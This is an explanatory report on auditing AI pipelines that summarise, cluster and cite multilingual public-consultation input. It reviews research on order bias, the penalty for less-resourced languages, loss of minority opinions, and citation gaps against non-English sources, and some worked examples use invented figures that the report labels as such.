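Two intermediate stages made the scores much more even, but evenness alone is a poor target. For the Claude models, the scores evened out partly because the first speakers' scores fell. Gemma 3's scores also became more even, but its fidelity stayed at about 0.1 throughout, so it represented all speakers almost equally badly.

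Summarising with a single intermediate stage did not reduce order bias in every model. For Phi-4, the published coefficients give a fidelity of 0.08 in the middle of the input and 0.55 at the end, a far larger gap than with no intermediate stage. Gemma 3 shows the same pattern, at 0.07 and 0.28. The paper's general conclusion that staged summarising reduces order bias holds for all five models only with the two-stage version.

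Earlier results for staged summarising were also mixed. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* reports that Ravaut and colleagues, in *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models* (2023), found that it helped with scientific papers but did harm in every other domain they tested. Cunningham, Cross and Greene think the stages have to follow the structure of the material, as their template of issues, positions, arguments and proposals does. That template suits politicians' speeches, but a resident in a citizens' assembly might just describe what happened when an automated system refused her a benefit, and it isn't obvious which of the four headings her story belongs under.

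Staging also takes more computing. An average debate of 25 speeches needs about 30 requests to a model instead of one, and 1,000 contributions would need about 1,005. But the auditor gets a condensed version of every contribution and can see whether a point disappeared during condensing or later.

### The language penalty in the debates

Speakers of less-resourced languages had lower fidelity scores, and summarising in stages did not solve this. The penalty was clearest in the two Claude models, where the intermediate stages had no evident benefit for speakers of languages other than English, except for medium-resource languages with Haiku 4.5. In the two small models, the researchers detected no penalty in the middle of a debate, but speeches there scored so low in every language that their scores had little room to fall further.

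The researchers had expected the penalty to disappear when the models worked from official English translations, but it did not. They suggest that the translations themselves may have lost content, since the Parliament often translates through a third language. The multilingual similarity score may also be too low for speeches in smaller languages. Each problem would produce a penalty with either transcript, even if the summarising step treated all languages alike. The study therefore gives good evidence of a gap between the original speeches and the final summaries, but much weaker evidence that summarising caused it.

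Speakers from left-of-centre parties also generally did better, mainly because the summaries included more of what they said. With Phi-4, this pattern became visible only in the staged summaries, which were less likely to leave speakers out because of their place in the debate. Similarly, if a summary drops most people in the middle of the file, an auditor who fixes that problem could uncover a language gap.

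### Whether order still matters in newer models and shorter texts

All five models in the parliamentary study date from 2025 or earlier. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence from tests of models including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 in several languages. One test hid the answer to a question in one of 20 documents and moved that document to five different positions. The average gap between the best and worst positions was 3.1 percentage points in English, 4.0 in Chinese and 4.6 in both Arabic and Spanish. In Arabic, the gap was only 1.2 points for GPT-5.2 but 6.2 for DeepSeek-V4. Models that reasoned at length before answering were less sensitive to position.

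With 500 questions per language, differences of a point or two could be chance. Finding one answer is also easier than representing 20 speakers fairly, so a model that passes this test may still underrepresent the middle of a debate when it summarises.

Position may affect short comments differently from speeches. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, had GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B summarise lists of 500 and 1,000 comments and found no consistent effect of a comment's position in the list. The paper's introduction nevertheless lists order bias among its findings, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites the paper as evidence of sensitivity to input order, but the experiment supports neither claim.

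The two studies also use different tests: in the parliamentary study, the summary has to attribute a point to the right speaker, while Zhu and colleagues only check whether it reflects an opinion, whoever voiced it. If fifty people oppose tariffs for the same reason, the fiftieth person's opinion scores well on the second test even if the model used only the first person's comment. Most consultation reports don't name participants, so organisers may have less reason to worry about the order of contributions, except for opinions that only a few people hold.

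### DeliberationBank and uncommon opinions

Zhu and colleagues mainly wanted to know how well summaries represent opinions, including uncommon ones. For their dataset, DeliberationBank, they asked people in the United States ten questions on topics such as tariffs, health care and AI, with 300 people answering each question. Five models wrote 750 summaries from samples of these 3,000 opinions. Another 4,500 people then each wrote their own opinion and rated a summary on how well it represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

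The researchers used these ratings to train DeliberationJudge, a small model that predicts how a person with a given opinion would rate a summary. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, which is far from perfect but better than general-purpose models, none of which exceeded 0.4. The researchers then used it to score summaries from 18 models. The models scored fairly close together, with averages over all four criteria ranging from 0.55 to 0.62. Scores improved as the input grew from 10 to about 100 opinions and then levelled off.

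Zhu and colleagues defined minority opinions in two ways, one of which relied on respondents' own judgement. For that test, they collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives, and asked respondents whether their view differed from that of most people in the US. The summaries were less representative of respondents who said yes, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

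For the other test, software turned every opinion into an embedding and identified those unusually far from their neighbours. On tariffs, it searched separately among supporters, opponents and neutral respondents, so an opinion could count as unusual because of its reasoning alone. One respondent, for example, argued that tariffs help restart conversations about race. Across all ten questions, the summaries represented such opinions less well, by an average of 0.036. The gap was only 0.001 for random groups of the same size, so group size cannot explain the result.

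A gap of 0.036 is modest. One point on the raters' five-point scale equals 0.125 on DeliberationJudge's scale, so the gap is a little under a third of a point, and the largest gap on tariffs is about two thirds of a point. Part of the gap could come from DeliberationJudge, which may be worse at recognising unusual opinions in a summary. Still, two definitions led to the same result, even though fewer than 10% of the opinions that met either one met both. People who felt they were in a minority often made ordinary points, and those with the most unusual arguments usually didn't see themselves as a minority.

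### When opinion and language coincide

DeliberationBank shows that summaries lose uncommon opinions. This affects English speakers too, such as someone with an unusual argument about tariffs. The study can't show whether summaries also lose more points from non-English contributions, because all the respondents lived in the United States and the study did not compare languages.

In a multilingual consultation, the two losses can easily fall on the same people. Residents who speak Swahili may have different experiences of schools or public offices from the English-speaking majority, and so raise points that few others do. A summary that favours common points will drop more of their statements, even if the translation is perfect. Translation errors can also make a common opinion look rare. If "a teacher must sign" is mistranslated as "a master must subscribe", the model may not match it to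 the same point made by forty English speakers.

To separate the effects, an auditor can have bilingual readers sort the original statements into common and uncommon opinions, and compare the languages within each group. These are invented results for 800 English and 200 Swahili statements:

| | English kept | Swahili kept |
|---|---|---|
| Common opinions | 648 of 720 (90%) | 96 of 120 (80%) |
| Uncommon opinions | 48 of 80 (60%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
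| All statements | 696 of 800 (87%) | 136 of 200 (68%) |

The overall gap is 19 percentage points. If the summary had kept Swahili statements at the English rates for each type of opinion, it would have kept 108 common and 48 uncommon ones, or 156 of 200 (78%). So nine of the 19 points arise because Swahili speakers expressed uncommon opinions more often. The other ten remain after accounting for the type of opinion, and could be due to a difference in how the pipeline handles the two languages.

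Better translation or a model that reads Swahili well might recover the ten points, but it would not recover the other nine. To recover those, the organisers would have to make room in the summary for points that few people raised.

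## Clustering: separation by language and absorption into the majority

A summary can report that some parents want a teacher to approve automated marks, but counting those parents requires grouping the statements that make this point. With thousands of short statements, organisers usually leave the grouping to software. Grouping errors change the numbers in the report, even when every statement reaches this stage with its meaning intact.

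### From single statements to named groups

BERTopic, a free program for finding topics in large collections of text, follows the usual steps. It first turns each statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that is commonly 768 or 1,024 long. A method called UMAP then shortens the list, sometimes to as few as five numbers. UMAP is designed mainly to keep each statement close to the statements that were its nearest neighbours before the shortening.

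The software then groups the statements. K-means, the method with moving centres described earlier, puts every statement in a group. HDBSCAN, which BERTopic normally uses, forms groups only where at least a minimum number of statements lie close together. It marks statements in sparse areas as noise, or outliers, and a report built on the groups leaves them out.

The last step gives each group a name. BERTopic scores every word in a group and keeps the highest-scoring ones, from which a person or a language model can write a heading:

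Score = tf × ln(1 + A / f)

Here tf is how often the word occurs in the group, f is how often it occurs in all groups, and A is the average number of words per group. Suppose A is 2,000 and a group contains mostly English statements and a few Swahili ones. "Teacher" occurs 50 times in the group and 100 times overall, so it scores 152. The Swahili word for teacher, *mwalimu*, occurs 8 times in the group and 10 times overall, so it scores 42. The formula gives rare words more weight, but the group still gets an English name because most of its text is in English.

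### Two opposite failures

Suppose 100 English speakers and 20 Swahili speakers say that a teacher must approve automated marks, and the organisers report only groups of at least 30 statements. If the software separates the languages, the Swahili statements either form a group too small to report or are treated as outliers. The report then counts 100 supporters of this view, all English speakers, instead of 120.

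The opposite failure is absorption. Suppose 40 Swahili speakers accept automated marking only if somebody first checks that it doesn't mark down pupils who are still learning English. The clustering software groups them with 400 English speakers who accept automated marking unconditionally, and names the group "Support for automated marking". The report then lists 440 supporters and omits the Swahili speakers' condition.

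Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2026), in *Claim2Vec*, counted both kinds of error in a collection of about 42,400 fact-checked claims that span 64 languages and should form 15,988 groups. Clustering with BGE-M3, an open multilingual embedding model, produced 8,474 split errors, where matching claims were separated, and 3,495 mismerge errors, where claims that did not match were grouped together. A different grouping method produced only 11,859 groups, many of which merged claims on broadly the same topic. Reducing one kind of error can therefore increase the other.

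These figures are not forecasts for a consultation. The correct groups contain fewer than three claims on average, whereas a consultation may have hundreds of statements per group. Language models also labelled most of the pairs used to build the correct groups, so the reference contains some errors.

### Why embeddings separate languages

Language bias is the tendency of embeddings to place texts by their language as well as by their meaning. Gong, Chaudhary and colleagues (2021), in *LAWDR*, describe an embedding as the sum of a language part and a meaning part. If the two parts are independent, the similarity of two texts is also a sum:

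Similarity = similarity of the language parts + similarity of the meaning parts

Take a Swahili statement about teachers approving marks. Its English translation might score 0.60 for meaning and nothing for language, a total of 0.60. A Swahili statement about school fees might score only 0.35 for meaning but 0.30 for language, a total of 0.65. The software would treat the statement about fees as the closer match. (These numbers are invented.)

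*Making Monolingual Sentence Embeddings Multilingual using Knowledge Distillation* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2020) contains the best-known early test for language bias. The test used sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, in ten language combinations. The researchers measured how well each model's similarity scores matched the human ranking, first within each combination and then with all pairs pooled. A biased model does worse on the pool because it ranks pairs from some combinations too high. The drop was 1.29 points out of 100 for Google's LaBSE and 0.92 for Facebook's LASER. It was 0.19 for Google's mUSE and 0.11 for the researchers' own model, both small enough to be chance.

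The drop was only 1.29 points, but when the researchers plotted LaBSE's embeddings of English sentences and their Russian translations, the two languages formed clearly separate groups. A ranking of sentence pairs can stay nearly the same even when most of a sentence's nearest neighbours are in its own language, and clustering depends heavily on those neighbours.

Gong and colleagues tested whether a simple program could tell the language of a sentence from its embedding alone. On English and French sentences from matching documents, the program was right 94.7% to 97.3% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers then removed the directions in which each language's embeddings varied most, which they took to represent the language. Accuracy fell to between 52.0% and 53.5%, hardly better than guessing.

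A model can reveal a text's language without grouping texts by it, so this test doesn't prove that clustering goes wrong. *It's not Greek to mBERT* (Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested clustering by language more directly. The researchers sorted word embeddings from multilingual BERT, an early Google model, into as many clusters as there were languages. The clusters matched the languages with a score of 80.5%, where 100% is a perfect match, and the score fell to 11.4% after the researchers removed the language component. The test used words in context, though, and a full statement gives a model more meaning to use.

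### What tests of newer embedders show

All of those models date from 2020 or earlier. Newer embedders often learn from very many matched texts in many languages, which should bring translations closer together. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this works for some models and languages but not others.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *LANGSAE EDITING*, tested multilingual-e5-large, an open embedder, on a collection with the same 488 passages in each of ten languages. For 900 Chinese questions, they examined the 20 passages with the most similar embeddings. Of the wrong passages among these, 97.7% were in Chinese, although Chinese made up a tenth of the collection. The model also found 72% of the correct passages for English questions, but 26% for Chinese and 18% for Russian ones. This was a search test, but if the statements most similar to each other in a consultation were also almost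 all in the same language, UMAP and HDBSCAN would have little chance of grouping statements across languages.

General language models can do badly as embedders without further training. *Steering beyond Language* (2026) tested LLaMA-2-7B, a Meta model from 2023, this way on parallel texts in eight languages. In 36.2% of comparisons, the original text was closer to an unrelated text than to its own translation.

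*M3DR* (2025), which describes a system for finding documents, reports contrary evidence. In plots of the system's embeddings at several points during training, related languages formed loose clusters early on, but all 15 languages overlapped by the end. This conclusion rests on looking at plots, which may hide smaller differences.

*Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) examined a model closely related to the one Kim and colleagues used. All of its embeddings share a large component, and the average for English sentences points only 13 degrees away from the average for ten languages. The paper concludes that this component is largely a property of the model, not of any language. This is compatible with the result for Chinese questions, because a component that all texts share does little to separate them, and much smaller differences between languages can still determine which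 text is nearest. The paper did not test how the model performs on multilingual tasks.

Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga provide the most useful comparison for an auditor, because they tested clustering itself and broke the errors down by language. After they trained BGE-M3 further on 28,000 pairs of matching claims, split errors fell from 8,474 to 6,383, but mismerge errors fell only from 3,495 to 3,258. Accuracy improved most for groups with several languages. Even then, error rates were consistently lower for languages such as Arabic, English, Portuguese and Turkish than for Czech, Dutch, Greek or Persian. Azerbaijani claims were mostly split, while Korean, Russian, Tamil and Thai claims were mostly merged wrongly. An average over all languages would hide both patterns. A separate error rate for each language would show which languages fare worse, but not whether the software splits their claims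 or merges them wrongly.

Long contributions cause a further problem because one embedding has to represent all of their content. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) tested jina-v3, another multilingual embedder, on texts that start in one language and continue in English. When the first of three segments was in German, its similarity to the embedding of the whole text was 0.77, compared with 0.49 and 0.47 for the two English segments. With five segments, the differences were much smaller, and some later segments were slightly more similar to the whole text than the first was. A person who switches language halfway through a long answer may be placed in a group that fits only the beginning. Splitting contributions into single statements before embedding them largely avoids this.

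### Removing the language part

If language forms a separate part of the embedding, software can try to remove it before clustering. Chang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Dimensions for Improving Clustering-based Cross-lingual Topic Models*, did this for topic models, programs that find the main subjects in a collection of texts. They first compared two languages by the average value of each number in their embeddings. Some numbers differed so much that they mostly indicated the language, and the researchers call these language-dependent dimensions. UMAP, which shortens the embeddings, made the problem worse. It preserves local neighbourhoods, so if a text's neighbours are mostly in its own language, the shortened embeddings separate the languages even more sharply.

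Their repair replaces UMAP with singular value decomposition, a standard method that describes the same embeddings with new axes at right angles. This gathers the scattered language differences into a few axes. One version deletes the axis on which the two languages differ most. A gentler version keeps every axis but gives them all the same scale, so a dominant language axis counts no more than any other.

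The researchers tested this on 163,150 pairs of English and Chinese thesis abstracts. Without the repair, BERTopic found one topic with the words "firm, market, financial" and another with the Chinese words for market, return and investment. With the gentler version of the repair, a single topic combined the English words "market", "return" and "stock" with their Chinese equivalents. A coherence score, which measures whether a topic's English and Chinese words tend to occur in matching texts, rose from −0.20 with UMAP to 0.17 or 0.18 with the two repairs, on a scale from −1 to 1. The gains were smaller on short news items and product reviews. The repairs hardly helped with the old multilingual BERT, presumably because it never learned to match meanings across languages, so removing the language part leaves little behind.

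Kim and colleagues instead trained a small network to rewrite each embedding as a combination of simpler features, switched off the features that were active in almost every text of a given language, and rebuilt the embedding. The share of Chinese among the wrong results for Chinese questions fell from 97.7% to 40.4%, a big improvement but still four times the share of Chinese in the collection. For Russian questions, the share of correct passages found rose only from 18% to 20%. This repair works on stored embeddings and takes a small fraction of the time needed to compute them again, but it requires knowing the language of each text.

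The thesis abstracts and the passages in ten languages had the same content in every language, but in a consultation, speakers of different languages often raise different subjects. If most of the Swahili statements concern school fees, the axis that best separates Swahili from English may partly represent school fees, and removing it would make fees harder to recognise as a topic. An auditor can reduce this risk by finding the language axis with parallel statements, which have the same content in both languages, and then removing that axis from the real contributions. For a consultation in ten languages, the auditor will probably need to remove more than one axis. Chang and colleagues tested only two languages at a time and say that larger mixtures need further work.

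### Sri Lanka's parliamentary debates

Clustering can group contributions by topic across languages. *Trilingual Topic Modeling of Sri Lankan Parliamentary Debates* (Dhanapala, Daishika and colleagues, 2026) clustered 19,553 speeches in Sinhala, Tamil and English, some of which mixed languages, without translating them. An older method based on which words occur together had split the topics by language. The researchers then embedded the speeches with BGE-M3, used UMAP to reduce each embedding from 1,024 numbers to five, and ran HDBSCAN, which produced 336 narrow topics. They merged these into 30 broad topics. Most of the broad topics contained speeches in more than one language, and only a few leaned towards Tamil or English.

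This is good evidence that a recent embedder can group real political speech by subject across quite different languages and scripts, but weaker evidence that the three languages fared equally well. The paper does not report the mix of languages in each topic. HDBSCAN also marked 6,921 speeches (35.4%) as noise, and the paper does not break this rate down by language. If HDBSCAN had discarded 30% of the Sinhala speeches and 60% of the Tamil ones, most of the remaining topics could still contain both languages.

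Some of the published topics suggest separation by language. The three key terms listed for "National Security, Ethno-Religious Tensions" are the Tamil words for terrorism, election and Buddhist. A topic on foreign policy and peacebuilding has English key terms, while one on international relations and human rights has Sinhala ones. Members of parliament may discuss different matters in different languages. But one subject may also have been split in two, or Tamil speeches on several subjects may have been grouped under a heading that fits only some of them. Someone would have to read the speeches to find out.

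The test with hand-labelled speeches cannot settle this either, because 273 of its 300 speeches are in Sinhala, 19 in Tamil and eight in English. Its main result also needs some care. HDBSCAN achieved a purity of 0.673, compared with 0.349 for k-means, where purity is the average share of a speech's group that has the same hand-assigned topic. The researchers treated each discarded speech as a group of one, which is always pure, and HDBSCAN discarded 41.7% of them. If x is the purity of the speeches it did group, then

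0.417 × 1 + 0.583 × x = 0.673

and x is about 0.44. HDBSCAN's groups are still purer than those of k-means, but by much less than the headline figures suggest. For a consultation, discarding four statements in ten would be hard to defend anyway.

### Summarising first, or counting votes

Clio, Anthropic's system for studying how people use Claude, has a model describe each conversation in a sentence or two, then embeds and groups these descriptions instead of the conversations themselves. If the descriptions are all in English, the embedder receives text in only one language. Translating every statement before clustering has the same effect.

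The difficulty moves to the summary step, because a condition left out of the summary cannot influence the grouping. To protect users' privacy, Clio also hides groups with too few users. That is sensible for a company studying private conversations, but in a consultation such a rule would hide small minorities.

Anthropic tested Clio on about 20,000 synthetic conversations in several languages, with topics known in advance, and reports that it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. An auditor would want that figure for each language separately and for contributions from real people, whose writing is less tidy than a model's on a set topic. A correct topic is also not enough, because "automated marking" would be the right topic for the Portuguese-speaking mother in the invented consultation even if her condition had been dropped.

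Polis, an open-source consultation platform, groups people by their votes instead of grouping texts. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. The software arranges the votes in a table with one row per person and one column per statement, then groups people whose rows are similar. If an English speaker and a Swahili speaker both agree that a teacher must approve the marks, their votes count the same, without an embedder having to match texts in two languages. Voting also offers some protection against absorption, since the mother can reject "Machines should mark exams" and support a version with her condition.

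But people can only vote on what they can read. If a Swahili statement has no translation, or a poor one, most participants will pass or miss its point. Swahili speakers who can read only a few of the statements will cast few votes, so the software will have little data for placing them in a group. And if nobody has written a statement that includes the mother's condition, she can only choose between positions that don't fit. Polis also can't sort recordings of a citizens' assembly, where people talk instead of voting.

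### Measuring both failures

A pipeline that groups text should be checked with several measures, because some detect only separation by language. The table below uses invented data to compare two pipelines that process the same 800 English and 200 Swahili statements.

| Measure | Pipeline A | Pipeline B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between cluster and language | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| English outliers | 80 of 800 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
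| Swahili outliers | 60 of 200 (30%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Parallel statements placed together | 8 of 100 pairs | 82 of 100 pairs |
| English members who accept the label | 612 of 720 (85%) | 648 of 720 (90%) |
| Swahili members who accept the label | 112 of 140 (80%) | 99 of 180 (55%) |
| English retention rate | 76.5% | 81.0% |
| Swahili retention rate | 56.0% | 49.5% |
| Relative retention | 0.73 | 0.61 |

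Agreement between cluster and language shows how much easier it is to guess a statement's language for somebody who knows its cluster. The calculation uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If p is each language's share of the statements, then

H = −(sum of p × ln p over all languages)

Agreement = 1 − (average H within clusters / H for all clustered statements)

The agreement between clusters and languages compares the average language entropy H within clusters, weighted by cluster size, with H for all clustered statements. It is 1 if every cluster contains only one language and 0 if every cluster has the same mix as the whole. Pipeline A's three clusters contain 400 English and 10 Swahili statements, 310 English and 10 Swahili, and 10 English and 120 Swahili. H is 0.444 for all its clustered statements and averages 0.147 within the clusters, so the agreement is 1 − 0.147 / 0.444 = 0.67.

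Researchers call this measure homogeneity. They often combine it with completeness, which measures whether each language stays in one cluster, to get the V-measure that Gonen and colleagues used. Homogeneity alone is clearer for an audit, because the V-measure falls if Swahili statements form five clusters of their own, even though they are still completely separated from the English ones. Small clusters can also contain mostly one language by chance, so the auditor should shuffle the language labels among the statements a few hundred times, recompute homogeneity each time, and check whether the real value is clearly higher than the shuffled ones.

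The auditor calculates each language's outlier rate by dividing its discarded statements by all its statements that entered the stage. Organisers sometimes judge clusters by the silhouette score, which is high when clusters are compact and far apart. They still need a breakdown by language, since statements can form a compact cluster because they share a language. When Dhanapala and colleagues compared embedders, LaBSE had the highest silhouette score, 0.90, and almost no outliers, but it produced just three topics from debates in three languages. They do not report whether those topics matched the languages.

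Parallel statements isolate the effect of language most directly. The auditor has people translate a sample of statements, adds both versions to the input and counts how many pairs end up in the same cluster. A pair fails if either version becomes an outlier. The share of pairs that end up together depends on the number of clusters. Pipeline B has only two large ones, so an English and a Swahili statement picked at random would share a cluster 41% of the time, and a pipeline with a single cluster would place every pair together. Testing pairs of English paraphrases also helps, because a change of wording can separate statements even within one language.

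For the last measure, the auditor shows participants the label of the cluster their statement was placed in, without the other statements in that cluster, and asks whether it describes what they said. If the participants can't be reached, bilingual readers can judge the label against the original statement. The stage's retention rate is the share of statements placed in a cluster multiplied by the share of those whose label is acceptable. For Swahili in pipeline A, that is 70% × 80% = 56%.

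### Why mixed clusters can still absorb a minority

Pipeline B keeps a smaller share of the Swahili statements than pipeline A, because 81 of the 180 it grouped have a heading that misstates them. Pipeline B still looks far better on the first four lines of the table, where the languages mix almost perfectly and Swahili statements become outliers no more often than English ones. Pipeline A has a different problem, which the retention rate does not measure. A view that people express in both languages may appear twice, with a smaller total each time.

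The measures of mixing are based only on which languages share a cluster, not on the content of the statements. Embeddings tend to place texts on the same subject close together, and "I accept automated marking" shares most of its subject matter with the same sentence plus a condition. When a group has 400 unconditional statements and 40 with a condition, the most frequent words and most of the examples given to a naming model will come from the 400. Parallel statements can't reveal the problem either, because the pair counts as a success if the English and Swahili versions of a conditional statement both land under "Support for automated marking".

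Removing the language part could increase absorption. While the embedder kept the languages apart, the 40 Swahili speakers who worry about pupils still learning English might have formed their own visible group, since 40 statements are enough to pass the threshold of 30. Once the software treats their statements like any others about marking, they lie close to the large English group and may be absorbed into it. The repair is still worth making, because otherwise views that both groups share stay divided, but the auditor should compare label acceptance before and after it.

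Organisers can address absorption without changing the embedder. They can sort statements by position before grouping them, with a separate category for conditional support, as in the stance test for translations. When a model names a group, they can give the model equal numbers of statements from each language and ask it which members the proposed heading does not fit. A Swahili reader can also check the Swahili statements in the largest groups, where a distinct claim is easiest to overlook. In pipeline B, that would mean reading 180 statements, perhaps an afternoon's work.

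## Selection and citation in the final report

Even after careful checking, the full set of clusters is too long for a city council to read. A consultation with 1,000 participants might produce 40 clusters, while the report has room for ten themes and twenty quotations. The organisers, or a model following their instructions, decide which themes come first, how to describe their support, whom to quote and which contributions to list as sources.

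### From clusters to pages

Organisers often rank themes by size, which is easy to defend but tends to put the concerns of a small language group near the end or in an appendix. Writers then have to describe the support for each theme, and "many parents" could mean 60 people or 600. If they use "many" for an English cluster and "some" for a Swahili cluster of the same size, readers will think the English speakers' view is more common. Giving the counts avoids this.

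Software can find quotations by proposing the statements closest to the centre of a cluster. In a cluster of 400 English and 40 Swahili statements, the English ones contribute 91% of the average that sets the centre. If the embeddings partly reflect language, nearly all the statements near the centre will be in English, even if a Swahili speaker made the point better. A model can also choose the quotations, as Claude did for Anthropic's study of 80,508 users.

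The last task is to attach sources. A model can cite a supporting contribution by number after each sentence as it writes, or software can search for supporting contributions once the text is finished. Either way, a sentence that is based on 120 contributions will usually cite only a few of them.

A view's prominence is its rank, space and stated support in the report. Citation is about whose words or contributions the report uses as evidence for that view. Suppose 100 English speakers and 20 Swahili speakers want a teacher to approve automated marks. A report that puts this view first, gives the total as 120 and quotes three English speakers gets the prominence right but cites no Swahili speakers. Another report might quote a Swahili speaker but give the total as 100 because the Swahili statements ended up in a separate cluster. Counting Swahili citations would rank the report with the wrong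 total higher, so an audit has to check prominence and citation separately.

### Changing only the cited document's language

Ordinary reports can't easily show whether a model cites a source less often because of its language, since sources in different languages usually differ in content too. *Linguistic Nepotism* (Ki, Carpuat and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by giving models the same documents in several languages.

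They started with 270 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Human annotators had collected short web passages as evidence for each question, three or four on average. Google Translate translated the passages into Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian, Spanish and Swahili. OpenAI's o3 model then wrote a short English answer to each question from the English passages, with one citation per sentence.

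Some of those citations might have been wrong, so the researchers filtered them. Three other models each picked the passage that best supported a sentence, and at least two had to pick the one o3 had cited. Another model checked that the passage implied the sentence. This left 792 verified statements, meaning sentences from the answers, not participants' contributions. Six people rated how well the cited passages supported a sample of 60 sentences. Sentences that had passed the filters averaged 4.15 out of 5, and those that had failed averaged 2.49.

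For the actual test, a model received the English question, the numbered passages and one finished sentence followed by an opening bracket. It had to predict the number that belonged in the bracket. The researchers repeated this for each sentence with the cited passage in English and in each of the eight other languages, and left all the other passages in English. Two figures describe the results:

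- Citation accuracy in a language = sentences for which the model's top prediction is the correct passage number / all sentences tested
- Citation gap = citation accuracy in that language − citation accuracy in English

A gap of −10 means the model picked the correct passage ten percentage points less often when that passage was not in English. The table gives citation accuracy, in per cent, for five of the languages. All six models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and the number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

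| Language of the cited passage | Aya23 8B | Qwen-3 8B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-3 14B | Gemma-3 27B | Llama-3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 60.0 | 62.6 | 67.4 | 83.0 | 86.2 | 85.9 |
| Spanish | 49.1 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 77.4 | 80.2 | 76.0 |
| Arabic | 43.2 | 47.6 | 59.5 | 72.6 | 78.4 | 67.3 |
| Bengali | 27.2 | 41.3 | 56.6 | 65.4 | 77.9 | 68.8 |
| Swahili | 22.4 | 30.4 | 53.0 | 54.7 | 74.0 | 67.3 |
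| Citation gap for Swahili | −37.6 | −32.2 | −14.4 | −28.3 | −12.2 | −18.6 |

Every model did worse in every other language than in English, and only one of the 48 gaps (French with Llama-3.1 8B) was small enough to be due to chance. The gaps varied widely. Aya23 8B found the correct passage 60.0% of the time in English but 22.4% in Swahili, or 37% as often. Gemma-3 27B fell from 86.2% to 74.0%, or 86% as often.

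Neither a developer's list of supported languages nor a model's size reliably predicts the gap. Qwen-3 14B officially supports Swahili, unlike Aya23, but its accuracy still dropped by 28 points. Llama-3.3 70B has a larger Swahili gap than the smaller Gemma-3 27B.

For all six models, the gap was widest when the cited passage was in the middle of the list. A Swahili contribution in the middle of an unshuffled file may therefore be disadvantaged by both its language and its position.

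Ki and colleagues also used ContextCite, which estimates how much each part of the source text influences a model's output by leaving parts out. The correct passage had the most influence when it was in English, so the gap probably reflects how the models use the passages as well as how they cite them.

### Preference for English or trouble reading Swahili

Ki and colleagues interpret the gap as a preference for English, but one of their own checks suggests that this is only part of the explanation. They put all the passages in the same language, so that a model had no English passage to choose instead. The question and the sentence stayed in English. For Swahili, citation accuracy in per cent was as follows:

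| Model | All passages in English | All passages in Swahili | Only the cited passage in Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya23 8B | 60.0 | 28.9 | 22.4 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 83.0 | 62.8 | 54.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 86.2 | 78.8 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 85.9 | 76.3 | 67.3 |

Even without competing English passages, 31 points of Aya23 8B's 38-point Swahili gap remain, as does more than half of the Swahili gap in each of the six models. That part is more likely to arise because the models have trouble matching an English sentence to a Swahili text. In Bengali, by contrast, Aya23's accuracy rises from 27.2% to 48.3% once the English passages are removed, so competition from English explains most of that gap.

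Instructing a model to treat all languages equally might help if the model interprets Swahili well yet is biased towards English, but it can't help if the model is unable to interpret the Swahili.

Translating everything into English first could help with both problems. In a smaller experiment, Ki and colleagues had Llama-3.3 70B write whole reports from documents that software had retrieved for each question. When all the documents were in English, the citations fully supported 34.4% of the sentences that needed them. The share fell to 27.9% when the Chinese documents were left in Chinese, 23.2% for Russian and 13.3% for Persian. But all four shares are low, and translating first carries any translation errors into the report.

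The language of the request also matters. The researchers also asked the questions in the eight other languages. In 28 of 48 combinations of model and language, accuracy was highest when the correct passage was in the language of the question and the others were in English. Being the only passage not in English may also have made it easier to find. A further test used questions and passages that people had originally written in each language. For Swahili questions, Gemma-3 27B chose the correct passage 74.6% of the time when it was in Swahili and 58.7% when it was translated into English. An organiser who asks for the report in English may therefore be giving English contributions an advantage.

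### Citing English documents that don't support the sentence

A model can also cite the wrong source because it is in English. Ki and colleagues tested this with 231 questions, each with one relevant Wikipedia passage and one on a related topic that did not answer the question. With both passages in English, Gemma-3 27B cited the relevant one 94.4% of the time. When the relevant passage was in Swahili and the other was still in English, this fell to 88.7%, or 13 more mistakes. For Aya23 8B, accuracy fell from 73.6% to 56.7%.

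Accuracy dropped below the English baseline in 41 of 48 combinations, stayed the same in one and rose in six, although the researchers write that it dropped "consistently". One of the rises was in Llama-3.1 8B, which was slightly more accurate when the relevant passage was in Swahili (97.4%) than in English (94.4%). The problem is real, but in the better models it affects a few per cent of citations.

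In a consultation, such an error might attach an English speaker's remark about exam stress to a sentence about teachers approving marks. Readers would see a plausible quotation on roughly the right subject, but the Swahili speaker who made the point would not be cited.

### What web documents can tell us about public input

These passages answer factual questions, and usually only one of them is the right source for a given sentence. But a sentence in a consultation report may have 120 equally good sources, and even a slight preference for English could then decide the choice almost every time. The test can't show how large the gap would be there.

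The test also starts from a finished sentence, so it measures only whether a model attaches the right number. It can't show whether a model writing its own report would mention the Swahili speakers' view at all. o3 wrote the sentences from the English passages, so their wording may match the English versions better than any translation, which could explain part of the gap.

Machine translation is another possible cause. Ki and colleagues found almost no correlation between a passage's estimated translation quality and citation accuracy. But when they repeated the test with another translation system, Gemma-3 27B's accuracy for Arabic fell from 78.4% to 26.4%. Since the language was the same, a bad enough translation can evidently produce a large gap by itself.

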